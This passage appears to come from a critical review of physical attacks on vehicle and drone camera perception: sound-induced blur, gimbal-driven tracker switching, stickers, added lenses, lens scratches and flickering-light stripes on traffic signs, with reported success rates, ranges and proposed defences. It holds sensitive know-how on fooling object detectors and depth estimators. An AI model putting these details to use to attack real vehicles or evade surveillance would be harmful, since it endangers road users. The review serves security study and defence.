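Hiding is the easiest goal because a detector can miss an object in many ways, and the program only has to find one blur that pushes the score below the threshold. The 100 per cent means that such a blur existed for every object tested. Ji and colleagues limited the blur's strength, but they did not report a rate for ordinary blur of similar strength. Guo and colleagues did report one for ABBA. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the careful choice of blur added in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

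Creating a particular object is much harder, since blur can only mix the pixels in the picture. A smear of grey road and shadow can pass for a car, and the program created cars in 57.5 to 90.5 per cent of attempts. It created stop signs, which need a red shape with an unusual outline, in only 0.5 to 16.5 per cent. The 46.2 per cent in the table comes from Apollo, which does not cover stop signs or traffic lights, so its average leaves out the hardest classes. Success in altering objects also varied by class. Turning a bus into a car often had a 100 per cent success rate, probably because the two look alike.

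The simulations do not show the daylight limit. Ji and colleagues sorted the pictures by time of day and found that creating and altering attacks worked slightly less well at night, when dark pixels leave less to blur. In a real camera, the longer exposures at night should make blurring easier, but their program did not capture this because it blurred finished pictures.

These detectors are now several generations old. *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, the 2023 journal extension of Poltergeist, tested the same five detectors and added two lane detectors, which find road markings.

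### A phone in a moving car

For the road test, Ji and colleagues fixed one smartphone inside a car to stand in for the car's camera and placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it. They drove through four scenes at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. In each scene they took a clear picture, used a remote computer to find a suitable blur, and played the sound. Once the sound had settled, they recorded five seconds of video. They tested three attack goals in each scene, which gave 12 videos, or 1,800 images, and ran the images through Faster R-CNN. The table shows the percentage of images in which the attack worked.

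| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1% | truck, 17.1% | car to bus, 81.4% |
| Crossroad | car, 100% | bus, 75.7% | car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car, 100% | truck, 43.9% | traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | car, 95.2% | person, 37.9% | car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

Success rates for creating and altering objects varied widely around their averages. A phantom bus at the crossroad appeared in three out of four images, while a phantom truck in the city lane appeared in about one in six. Each figure comes from a single five-second video, and neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical, so the test is closer to 12 independent trials than to 1,800. The attacker's goal also differed from scene to scene, so the effects of scene and goal can't be separated.

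The hiding result is stronger because it held in all four scenes and in nearly every image in a run of 150. Tracking software could not keep track of an object that went undetected for five seconds. Ji and colleagues did not report how often the detector missed the same person or cars without the sound, but the blur probably caused most of the misses, since the object was hidden in at least 95 per cent of images.

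The conditions favoured the attacker because the speaker was in the car and stayed in a fixed position relative to the phone. Ji and colleagues also found that the attack needed more power as they moved the speaker from 10 to 120 centimetres away. Even 120 centimetres is less than the gap between a car and the kerb in most traffic. Ordinary noise was less of an obstacle, because speech, white noise and other tones at the same volume barely changed the sensor's readings.

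Ji and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They attacked smartphone cameras and did not carry out a full attack on the built-in camera of any autonomous vehicle. Their model assumes a stabiliser that makes an exactly equal and opposite correction, whereas real ones are more complicated. They designed the attack for single images, although the videos suggest that it can last. They conclude that it is "not clear what products today are at risk". A car camera bolted to the windscreen may have no stabiliser, in which case sound could not blur its images in this way.

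### Blur alone against a stop sign

Later work from the same laboratory reports a much lower figure for blur alone. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined sound with a printed pattern that has little effect until a particular kind of blur makes a detector misread it. They mounted a phone on the front of a small self-driving test vehicle and drove it towards a stop sign on closed roads at 5 to 15 kilometres an hour. With the pattern on the sign, the attack hid the sign in nearly every image. When they used similar sound without the pattern, blur hid the sign in only 3.3 per cent of images, even in the most successful run of 150 consecutive images.

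The gap between 3.3 and 98.3 per cent has several possible causes. Ji and colleagues computed a blur for each scene, while Zhu and colleagues used one that was easy to produce. They also point out that some computed blurs can't be made in practice, because a single sound disturbs two of the gyroscope's axes at once. The objects differed too, as nobody tried to hide a stop sign in the Poltergeist road test, and stop signs were among the easiest objects to detect in the pixelated pictures that Pathak and colleagues used. Given the 2023 result, it is hard to treat 98.3 per cent as a general success rate for hiding objects with sound.

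Zhu and colleagues tested longer distances than the Poltergeist team, playing the sound from 5 centimetres away, from a following vehicle about a metre away, and from the roadside. From the roadside, hiding worked in every image of the best 50-image run at up to 6 metres and in 70 per cent at 7 metres. The success rate for creating a phantom stop sign fell from 98 per cent at 5 metres to 48 per cent at 7. These rates are for the pattern and the sound together. The roadside device was a panel 30 centimetres square that used 500 times the power of the one beside the camera, and Zhu and colleagues say that people might notice it. A roadside attacker also has to allow for the Doppler shift, the change in the sound's pitch as the vehicle approaches.

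The experiments showed little difference between daytime, dusk and backlight. However, the "daytime" condition measured only 2,000 lux, the brightness of a dull, overcast day, whereas direct sun gives tens of thousands. The phone probably used much longer exposures than it would have on a sunny afternoon, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the daylight limit.

### Audible sound and the claim of longer range

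Both of those attacks used sound too high for people to hear, which fades quickly in air. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory study *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tried low, audible notes instead. They argue that these could work from further away because low sound travels further and bends around obstacles.

They used a webcam with no stabiliser, so the attack worked differently, by shaking the camera itself with sound. They suspect that the loosely held autofocus lens moved most. They fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker and pointed it at a monitor showing 100 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For each picture, they recorded three seconds of video at each of many notes, plus a control without sound, and ran YOLO11 on the recordings.

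In two narrow ranges of pitch, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 per cent and the average confidence by over 7 per cent. Most other pitches made little difference. The study also shows examples of each kind of error, such as a traffic light identified as a person and bowls that were not detected.

The detection rate here is the proportion of the detector's outputs that scored at least 0.5, not the proportion of real objects it found. If blur makes the detector miss a bowl completely, the bowl is left out of the calculation, while a high-scoring detection of a person who isn't there counts as a success. The fall of nearly 10 per cent may therefore understate the damage, and it is not comparable with Ji and colleagues' 98.3 per cent, which measures something different.

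The experiment provides no evidence that the effect works at longer range, because Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues kept the distance between speaker and camera effectively at zero. The vibration could pass straight through the mount. Through air, the effect would almost certainly be weaker, because a low note presses on the front and back of a small webcam almost equally and so moves it very little.

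Air absorbs low notes more slowly than high ones, but lowering the pitch would not remove the main obstacle to longer range. Over a few metres, sound weakens more from spreading out than from absorption, and it spreads at any pitch. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the energy arriving at 7 metres is about half of what arrives at 5. People nearby can also hear an attack that uses audible sound. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suggest that several speakers could confine the sound to a small area, but they did not try this.

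The researchers acknowledge that they tested one camera model, without a full stabiliser, and one fixed source of sound. Their study adds to Poltergeist some evidence that a camera without a stabiliser is not automatically safe, at least when something solid carries the vibration to it.

Lasers are another proposed way to extend the range. A pulsed laser can make sound at a distant point, either in the air or by heating a surface. Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling Laser-Induced Acoustic Interference in Computer Vision-Assisted Vehicles*, tested both methods on a bare gyroscope and a commercial drone. Both changed the bare gyroscope's readings. The drone's video changed visibly only when the laser acted directly on the drone's body, not when it made sound in the air. In an earlier test, a focused beam could quickly burn a hole in plastic. The laser focused only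 7 centimetres from its lens, so this was not a long-range test either.

Shamsi and colleagues then copied the blur from the drone's video onto stored pictures, which lowered YOLOv8's average precision by 41.1 per cent. For the laser blur, their results for two different picture collections are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. They concluded that larger models resist the blur better, but they tested the small model on pictures of car parks and drones and the larger ones on COCO, so the difference could come from the pictures.

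### Drones that follow the wrong person

The same weakness in motion sensors can affect where a camera points. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view steady. If sound falsifies the gyroscope's reading, the motors turn the camera to correct for a rotation that never happened.

Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used this against drones that follow a chosen person or vehicle. Tracking software predicts where the target will be in the next frame and looks for it there. If the camera suddenly swings a little, the target shifts away from the predicted position in the image, and another person nearby may appear there instead. The tracker may switch to that person or lose track of everyone.

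Banshee does not depend on motion blur, which Li and colleagues included in their simulations but found to be minor. It is therefore more a close relative of a physical degradation attack than an example of one. It is relevant here because it succeeds at the system level, making the drone follow the wrong person.

In simulations using five trackers and the measured responses of two commercial gimbals, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 75.0 per cent of trials and either switch or lose its target in 93.6 per cent. The earlier conference poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, by Li, Brewington and colleagues, reports a combined rate of 98.3 per cent in its abstract and 96.1 per cent in its main text. The final paper's lower figure is preferable.

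In simulations without an attack, four of the five trackers never switched or lost their target. The fifth, a simple motion-based tracker called SORT, did so in 24 per cent of trials, and in 75 per cent when the drone flew in strong, gusty wind. The attack raised that to about 95 per cent, so wind alone accounted for much of the decline in SORT's performance. However, the attack often made trackers switch to the other person, which wind rarely did.

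Trackers that also compare the target's appearance switched to the wrong person more often than motion-based ones, up to 97.2 per cent of the time. They were good at locking on to something that looked like a person, so they switched where a simpler tracker might have lost its target.

Li and colleagues also ran 110 physical trials on one high-end drone. Of these, 79.1 per cent ended in a switch and 95.5 per cent ended in either a switch or a loss. The table shows the results for each condition.

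| Set-up | Trials | Switched | Switched or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone on a stand, device attached to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| Drone on a stand, speaker about 10 cm below | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| Drone hovering, device attached to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need physical access, since the speaker did as well as the attached device. That result is only for a stationary drone with a speaker 10 centimetres away. In the ten flight trials, the only tests against the drone's own tracking software, they attached the sound source and a motion sensor to the gimbal beforehand. They cite other research to suggest that the attack could work from more than 100 metres away, but did not test this. The conference's reviewers raised the same concern, and noted that the flight tests used few targets and controlled scenes.

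The attacker in this scenario also needs an identical drone to study, live measurements of everyone's position, and often an accomplice to walk near the target. This is a lot to arrange, but someone determined to escape a surveillance drone might manage it.

Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, found a weakness in trackers with a longer memory too. These newer trackers carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame. This reduces the effect of a single bad frame, but if an attack corrupts the description, the error passes on to later frames. The researchers simulated blur from sound and stripes from electromagnetic interference, using full knowledge of the trackers. The largest drop, about 30 points on a standard tracking score, came from a group of attacks that includes direct changes to the pixels, so it does not measure the effect of sound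 alone.

### Defences

Most of the proposed defences remain untested. Ji and colleagues suggested wrapping the motion sensor in sound-absorbing material, filtering out implausibly fast vibrations before the electronics digitise them, and adding a microphone that would raise an alarm. They also proposed a second, software-based stabiliser that uses only the picture, training detectors on blurred images, and combining the camera with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They tested none of these. The benefit of adding radar or lidar would depend on how the software combines the sensors. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, working radar did not make up for a blurred camera.

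Zhu and colleagues tested several software defences that clean the picture before recognition, for example by compressing it or smoothing out fine detail. Strong cleaning stopped some of the attacks but also made the detector worse on ordinary pictures. The tests provide little evidence about blur on its own, because the cleaning methods are meant to disrupt the printed pattern.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues state that standard defences, including training on attacked images, do not work against vibration because the damage happens before the image exists. They did not test this, and the argument is doubtful. A detector receives only the finished image, so training on blurred images can help regardless of what caused the blur. Such training helped the classifier that Guo and colleagues trained on ABBA's blur.

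Li and colleagues consider sound insulation costly and heavy for drones, and a louder sound might overcome it. They prefer a defence, which they have not built, that estimates the camera's movement from the video and compares it with the gyroscope's reading. The two normally agree, so a mismatch would suggest an attack. This would need only a software update, but an attacker who could also manipulate the video estimate might evade it.

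In tests of simpler measures, a tracker that already compensates for camera movement gave little protection and switched targets more often than SORT did. Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second lowered the attack's success rate, especially against appearance-based trackers, because the target jumps a shorter distance between frames. Limiting how fast the gimbal can turn also helped, though a drone with a slower gimbal may lose a fast-moving target even without an attack.

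The exposure formula suggests a defence against the blur itself that Ji and colleagues do not list. The camera could limit its exposure time whenever its motion sensor gives strange readings. In the dusk example, a limit of 1/250 of a second would cut the smear from 8 pixels to 1. The picture would be darker and noisier, which also harms recognition, so the limit would help only if the noise harms detection less than the blur does.

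## Experiments with altered lenses and interfering light

Sound attacks blur an image by moving parts of the camera, while other attacks change the light that reaches the sensor. An attacker who can touch the camera can put a sticker, a second lens or a scratch in the light's path. One who can't may be able to light a sign so that the camera records stripes across it but people see nothing unusual. Researchers have made both methods work on real cameras, though mostly with scenes, lighting and software they chose.

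### Dots and imitation raindrops

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, describe their attack as the first to alter the camera's view instead of the object. They printed six small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over a lens. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a wide, faint blotch. Below a certain size, shrinking the dot makes the blotch fainter but no smaller. The attacker can therefore control little except the colour and position of each blotch.

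Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a classifier whose inner workings they knew. They used a program to search for dots that would make it mistake one kind of object for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse. They then filmed real objects through stickers bearing these dots, at various angles and sizes, collecting 1,000 frames for each of five pairs of labels. The tests did not involve a vehicle. The classifier gave the label they wanted in about 52 per cent of frames and the correct label in 27 per cent. It labelled a street sign as a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames.

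The 49.6 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, on stored pictures with ten simulated dots. With six dots, the success rate for keyboards in stored pictures was only 36 per cent. The videos probably did better because each showed a single object, whereas the stored pictures showed many different keyboards. Li and colleagues give no results for the same videos without a sticker, so it is uncertain how many of the errors the sticker caused, although 605 "guitar pick" labels are very unlikely to be due to chance. ResNet-50 is now about a decade old, and it labels whole pictures without locating the objects in them.

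*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) proposed a sticker that imitates raindrops, which an observer might take for ordinary weather. The software simulates each drop by blurring a small patch of the picture and bending it as a fish-eye lens would, then searches for the most harmful positions. The accuracy of VGG-19, another old classifier, fell from 100 to 59 per cent with 20 drops and to 39 per cent with 40. Accuracy fell most for objects with close lookalikes. With 40 drops, VGG-19 correctly labelled only 4 per cent of the pictures of one breed of hound, but 60 per cent of those of parrots.

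In one comparison, randomly placed drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, while carefully placed drops lowered it by 60. ABBA, the designed motion blur, was also more effective than ordinary blur, but by a smaller margin.

All these figures come from water drops drawn on stored pictures. A real sticker might not give the same results, because water on a lens bends light, while printed ink mostly blocks or tints it. The dots that Li and colleagues printed came out as tinted blotches.

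### A second lens in front of the camera

Driving software needs the distances to objects around the car, and some systems estimate them from a single camera picture, which is called monocular depth estimation. One picture does not determine distance, so the software relies on clues learned from examples. Size is an important clue, because a car twice as far away looks half as large.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, tried to falsify this clue with a small extra lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. One type of lens makes objects look smaller and so further away, and the other makes them look larger and nearer. If software judged distance by size alone, the false distance would be

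d′ = d / m

where d is the true distance and m is the magnification. A lens that shrinks a car to 0.8 of its normal size would move it from 9 metres to 11.25.

Monodepth2, a depth model from 2019, evidently uses clues besides size to estimate a vehicle's distance, perhaps including the vehicle's position on the road. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged a vehicle threefold in a stored picture, the model's estimate fell from 24.7 metres to 11.4, where the formula gives 8.2. When they shrank another vehicle to 0.6 of its size, the estimate rose only from 14.0 metres to 14.8, far short of the formula's 23.3.

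The physical tests used a phone and a research car with cameras on its roof. They covered lenses of several strengths, with objects 6, 9 and 12 metres away. The tests also included filming from a moving car, but the measured results come from the fixed distances.

They report an average error of 11.48 per cent with the shrinking lenses. This is the gap between the model's estimate and the false distance the attacker intended, so a low figure means the attacker controlled the estimate well. It does not show how far the estimate moved. Without any extra lens, the model's estimates were already wrong by about 8 per cent on average.

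One strong lens raised the phone's distance estimate for an object 9 metres away from 9.9 metres to 13.6, close to the intended 13.2. On the research car, the same lens should have raised the estimate for an object 6 metres away to 8.8 metres, but the estimate fell from 6.5 metres to 5.1.

Blur explains many of these failures. Car cameras usually have a fixed focus, so an extra lens puts whatever is behind it out of focus. The enlarging lenses caused more blur, and their average error was 29.84 per cent. In several settings, the blur made YOLOv8, the object detector, miss the car altogether. Zhou and colleagues left those settings out of the average, including six of the 27 on the research car, four of them at 6 metres. Leaving them out makes sense for an attacker who wants a particular false distance, but it hides what may be the more dangerous result, because failing to detect a car is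 probably worse than misjudging its distance by a few metres.

Zhou and colleagues admit that their prototype is "noticeable" and that a blur detector could expose it. In a longer version of the work, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhou, Yan and colleagues ran three existing blur detectors on a picture taken through an enlarging lens, and the blurred area stood out. They show only one picture and give no false alarm rate. Mud or rain would presumably trigger such a detector too, but a car should detect those as well.

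They also argue that extra cameras would not prevent the attack. When they stitched together the views of three front cameras, one of them behind the added lens, the false distance remained. However, they gave the stitched image to a model designed for a single camera. A system that compares overlapping views of the same object might detect a mismatch between them.

### Scratches that turn headlights into streaks

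SLASH, an attack by He and colleagues, is meant to do the same kind of damage with one or two small scratches on the lens or its clear cover. The scratches look like ordinary wear.

A scratch scatters light mainly in one direction. It is so close to the lens that it is badly out of focus, so the scattered light from a bright lamp spreads into a long, soft streak. The scratch sets the streak's direction, and the lamp's position determines where along that line the streak appears. When the lamp is an oncoming car's headlight, the streak moves with the car. In even light, the scratch has almost no visible effect.

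The streak can cover the edges, highlights and point of contact with the road that a depth model uses to infer distance. He and colleagues wrote a program that chooses scratches to make the model consistently underestimate or consistently overestimate a vehicle's distance across a sequence of frames. The attacker needs approximate details of the camera and a depth model to experiment on, but no access to the car's own software.

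They first drew the streaks on 892 stored frames from nuScenes, the collection of real drives also used in the camera and radar tests. The table shows the average change in estimated distance at night, after subtracting the model's error on the clean picture.

| Depth model | Random scratches | Scratches meant to bring the vehicle nearer | Scratches meant to push it further away |
|---|---|---|---|
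| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The largest shifts, 32 per cent nearer and 36 per cent further away, came from two different models. The attack barely moved vehicles further away in MonoDepth2's estimates and barely brought them nearer in DCPI-Depth's, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model might achieve little. Random scratches shifted the estimates by up to 7.8 per cent, which suggests that a worn lens cover is a minor hazard even without an attacker.

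Because a real attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which cars the victim will meet, He and colleagues chose scratches using one set of scenes and tested them on others, with vehicles at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect. In the weakest case, a shift of 15.4 per cent fell to 3.6 per cent. Software that detects whole vehicles in three dimensions was less affected than the depth models, with a largest average shift of 8.5 per cent. In daytime scenes, though, it missed between 5 and 8 per cent of the vehicles it had found in the clean pictures.

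In the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other behind identical covers and scratched only one cover. A white SUV then drove towards them beside a car park. The researchers had no independent measurement of its distance, so they compared the two cameras' estimates. The scratch affected the estimates when the SUV was roughly 15 to 30 metres away, and most strongly at about 20 metres. In the strongest case, in daylight, the model estimated the distance as about 26 metres through the scratched cover and 20 metres through the clean one.

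The researchers also repeated the approach with the scratched cover in place and the SUV's lights off. The average change was 0.1 per cent for one model and 1.6 per cent for the other, which is good evidence that light striking the scratch caused the shift. The night results are less precise, because two clean cameras differed by 3.3 per cent with one model and 5.7 per cent with the other. This was probably because they saw the headlights from slightly different angles.

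In another test, the SUV was stationary with its headlights pointed straight at the cameras. The software missed the vehicle in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1 per cent of frames from the clean one. With the headlights on high beam, it missed the vehicle in every frame from both cameras, so strong enough glare can prevent detection even without a scratch.

Two cameras side by side can measure distance by comparing their views, much as two eyes do. In one experiment, He and colleagues scratched the cover of one camera in a commercial stereo pair and left the other clean. Where the scratch caused a streak in the image, the system measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. The clean camera could not correct the error because the method depends on matching the two pictures.

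None of the three software defences the researchers tried was enough. Flare-removal software reduced the shift but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the shift larger. Training the depth model on scratched pictures helped only until the researchers designed new scratches against the retrained model. They suggest checking the lens itself.

### Access and disguise

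All of these alterations need time alone with the camera, and someone with that much access could simply paint over the lens. A carefully designed scratch is probably more useful to an attacker because a car can easily detect a black picture and warn the driver, whereas a slightly wrong distance estimate may raise no alarm.

Attacks that are harder to notice give the attacker less control. Zhou and colleagues could slide their extra lens by remote control during a drive to change the false distance, but anybody looking at the camera could see the device. A dotted sticker is smaller, but it marks every frame, and a mechanic who finds it has no innocent explanation for it. A scratch looks like wear and does nothing until a suitable light strikes it, but the attacker can't adjust it afterwards, and it works only for vehicles within a certain range of distances and angles. The scratch also fails,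 He and colleagues found, when streaks from many other lamps hide the intended one, so it may work poorly on busy streets at night.

Deliberate scratches that look like wear would also be hard for investigators to identify. Random scratches shift estimated distances too, so a scratched cover on a crashed car would be weak evidence of an attack. A garage would not need to tell the two kinds apart, since replacing worn covers removes both.

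### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Most cheap cameras have a rolling shutter, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see can leave stripes in the picture. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to make a classifier mislabel objects that looked normal to people in the room.

They describe the brightness of a point in row y of the picture as

I = A + B · g(y)

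where A is its brightness in the room's ordinary light, B is the brightness that the lamp adds when fully on, and g(y) is the lamp's average output, from 0 to 1, while that row gathers light. Suppose the lamp is on half the time. With a very short exposure, some rows gather light only while it is on, so g is 1, and others only while it is off, so g is 0. The result is strong stripes. With an exposure that spans ten full flickers, every row gets about half the lamp's light, g is 0.5 everywhere, and the stripes vanish.

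The attacker can colour the stripes by varying the lamp's red, green and blue light separately. The pattern still consists only of horizontal bands, which limits the false labels it can produce. Sayles and colleagues used the software to find which wrong labels were easy to produce, then targeted those. In simulation, the software labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 99 per cent of cases, but a rifle as binoculars in only 35 per cent.

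For the physical test, the researchers photographed a real mug under the lamp with a phone. They knew the inner workings of the classifier, ResNet-101. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, it labelled 84 per cent of 167 photographs from different positions as perfume. At 1/750 the rate was 72 per cent. The "up to 84 per cent" in the abstract comes from this test, which covered one mug and one false label. The test did not involve moving the phone towards the mug or finding the mug in a cluttered scene.

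### Opposite demands on exposure

In separate tests, Sayles and colleagues varied only the exposure time. The attack worked about 94 per cent of the time at 1/750 of a second or shorter and stopped working above 1/250 of a second. Motion blur, by contrast, increases with exposure time.

The two attacks therefore suit different conditions, and a defence against one can help the other. The short exposures that protect a camera from sound might make it vulnerable to the stripes. On these figures, an exposure of about 1/200 of a second looks like a fair compromise, since the stripes have gone and the smear in the earlier dusk example would be only slightly over a pixel. This is a rough guess from one phone, one mug and one assumed rate of rotation. A camera also could not hold that exposure in every light, because it would be too long for bright sun and too short for a dark road.

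The stripe attack works best when the lamp is bright compared with the surrounding light, because a large A in the formula makes the stripes faint. This conflicts with the need for a short exposure. Cameras choose short exposures in bright places, where a lamp adds relatively little light, and long ones in dim places, where the stripes average out. Sayles and colleagues set the exposure themselves. They expect the attack to suit dim or controlled indoor lighting, such as a hacked light bulb near a home security camera, but a camera on automatic there might well choose an exposure too long for the stripes. An attacker could use a stronger lamp, which raises B without needing a darker room.

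### Striped traffic signs on a real road

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea outdoors, against a moving car. Its system, GhostStripe, lights a traffic sign with a flickering lamp. The car's camera records coloured bands on the sign, while a driver sees only a well-lit stop sign.

A moving car makes this harder. Unless the lamp's flicker matches the camera's frame rate, the stripes drift up or down between frames and the wrong label keeps changing. The sign also grows and shifts in the picture as the car approaches, so stripes that fit it at 30 metres no longer fit at 15. Guo and colleagues measured the car's distance with a roadside device and adjusted the light continuously.

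A steady wrong label matters because a car could treat a sign that seems to change every fraction of a second as a fault and hand control back to the driver. With roadside equipment alone, the attacker can keep the stripes still but can't control where they fall on the sign, and so can't choose which wrong label the system gives. That choice requires knowing exactly when the camera starts each frame. A second version of GhostStripe gets this timing from a small sensor clipped to the camera's power wire. Installing the sensor requires access to the car, perhaps through a dishonest mechanic, which removes the main advantage of attacking with light.

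For the road test, Guo and colleagues fitted a camera under a car's windscreen, using the type specified in the reference design for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They drove towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on partly cloudy days, and the camera could see the whole sign from 32 metres away down to 10. The table shows average results for the stop sign. "Steady wrong label" is the share of frames given the most common wrong label or, where the attacker chose a label, given that label.

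| Method | Sign misread | Steady wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Flicker as in the 2021 work, without timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Roadside equipment only | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Sensor on the car, light not adjusted as it moves | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Sensor on the car, light adjusted | at least 89.5% | 83.2% |

The 94 and 97 per cent in Guo and colleagues' summary come from the best runs of the two versions. The averages for a steady wrong label were about 50 and 83 per cent. Random stripes had almost no effect, so the classifier was not sensitive to just any odd colouring.

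The results in the table are for an attacker who knows the classifier's inner workings. An attacker who could only run a copy of the classifier and see its outputs did almost as well on the stop sign, with 73.4 per cent misread using roadside equipment and 82.4 per cent given the chosen label using the sensor. The gap was wider in other cases. For a yield sign, the roadside attack had a success rate of 54.8 per cent with full knowledge and 0 without it. Some false labels were also much harder to produce than others. When the attacker lacked full knowledge, the classifier labelled the stop sign as a 30-kilometre speed limit in 99.9 per cent of frames, but as an "end of no passing" sign in only 22.4 per cent.

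The attack became stronger as the car approached. At the furthest point, the classifier misread 77.6 per cent of frames and gave the chosen label in 46.7 per cent. Within 25 metres, it misread more than 97 per cent and gave the chosen label in more than 80 per cent. By contrast, the printed patterns that Wang and colleagues tested worked mainly at long range. An attack that works best close to the sign leaves the car much less chance to recover.

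These numbers may not apply to other cars. Guo and colleagues used a small classifier, of a design from the early 2010s, that they had trained themselves on German signs. They recorded video of its mistakes but did not let it control the car. The slow speed also helps the attacker. At 10 kilometres an hour, the car takes about 8 seconds to go from 32 metres to 10 metres from the sign. At 50 kilometres an hour it takes about 1.6 seconds, and the roadside equipment has to follow a sign that grows five times as fast in the camera image.

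### Repairing the striped sign

In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a defence against their own attack. GhostBuster is software that works between the camera and the sign classifier. One part checks a sign for suspicious stripes, and the other tries to restore the sign's natural appearance before classification.

GhostBuster brought the classifier's accuracy back to 80 per cent in over half of the trials, and to 100 per cent in over 5 per cent of them. In many trials accuracy remained below 80 per cent, and even at 80 per cent the classifier misreads one frame in five. A car could correct the remaining errors by majority vote over several frames if they are scattered, but not if they come in a run just before the junction. An attacker who knew about GhostBuster might also design stripes that survive it, as He and colleagues designed scratches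 to work against a retrained depth model.

A sensor with a global shutter would remove the cause of the stripes because it exposes all rows at the same time, though a flickering lamp can still brighten or tint the whole frame. Some sensors of the type used in cars have global shutters, but Guo and colleagues note that rolling shutters remain common in cars because they balance cost and image quality well.

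### Lasers, infrared marks and electromagnetic interference

An attacker can produce stripes without lighting the sign by pointing a laser at the camera. In their review of earlier work, Guo and colleagues describe one laser attack whose stripes, overlaid on pictures, made a detector miss up to 75 per cent of objects. In a driving simulator, the attack noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Another attack laid a coloured stripe over a traffic light so that software misread its colour. Both require the attacker to hit the small camera lens on a moving car.

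In 2025, researchers combined the two ideas in a printed patch that is harmless until a laser disturbs the camera's image, much as the patterns of Zhu and colleagues were harmless until triggered by sound. This is a borderline degradation attack because the laser degrades the image but the patch causes most of the deception.

Infrared marks fit the definition less closely because they change how a sign looks to the camera without reducing image quality. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that reflects an infrared laser off a traffic sign, and the camera records the reflection as a purple or magenta spot. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter. A filter should also weaken the near-infrared marks that researchers tried on signs in 2026.

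Electromagnetic interference fits the definition better, although it involves no light. The sensor sends its readings to the processor as electrical signals, and a strong enough radio signal nearby can corrupt them on the way, leaving bands of missing or wrongly coloured rows. Researchers demonstrated this on real cameras in 2023, and Bouzidi and colleagues simulated the resulting stripes in their tests of tracking software. Changing the exposure time should not prevent the damage, because it happens after the sensor has gathered the light. Shielding the cable is a more obvious remedy.

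### From a wrong distance to a collision

None of the physical tests of lenses, scratches or striped signs let the misled software drive a real car. The closest substitute is a simulation in the longer version of the added-lens work, in which Zhou and colleagues had a virtual Tesla approach a fire engine in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car stopped behind the fire engine when given correct distances, but braked too late and crashed when given the false distance.

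The simulation that produced that crash didn't use a depth model. CARLA supplies the exact distance to everything in the scene, and Zhou and colleagues overwrote part of that data by hand. The simulation shows, unsurprisingly, that a planner crashes if it is given a sufficiently wrong distance, but it doesn't show that a lens on a real car would produce such an error for long enough to cause a crash.

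In the scratch experiment, a car placed a stationary vehicle at 26 metres when it was at 20. At 50 kilometres an hour, that 6-metre error is roughly equal to 0.4 seconds of travel. The effect fades at about 15 metres, and a car at that speed needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so a system that waited for its estimate to fall before braking hard would get the correct distance very late. The error might matter little if the system had already begun to slow down at 40 metres, outside the range where the scratch worked.

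Zhou and colleagues expect lidar or radar, which could supply the correct distance, to defeat the added lens unless the software keeps using the camera's estimate. He and colleagues say the effect of a scratch would depend on how much weight the system gives to the camera. The roof cameras and exposed covers in these experiments are easy to reach, but Zhou and colleagues note that commercial driver-assistance cameras usually sit in the cabin or are built into the bodywork. He and colleagues have not tested a scratched windscreen, where the curve of the glass, its coatings and its greater distance from the lens could all change the streak.

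## Measurements on commercial cars

Most of the tests with sound, lenses and light ended once software misread an image. It is harder to establish whether a car would then do something wrong, and researchers have argued about this for years.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argue in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an attack that works from one spot will fail in most of the frames a moving car records, because the car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs to mislead the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to a few metres from a full-sized sign. At 0.5 metres, the most effective alteration cut the detection rate from 65 to 29 per cent. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the unaltered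 ones.

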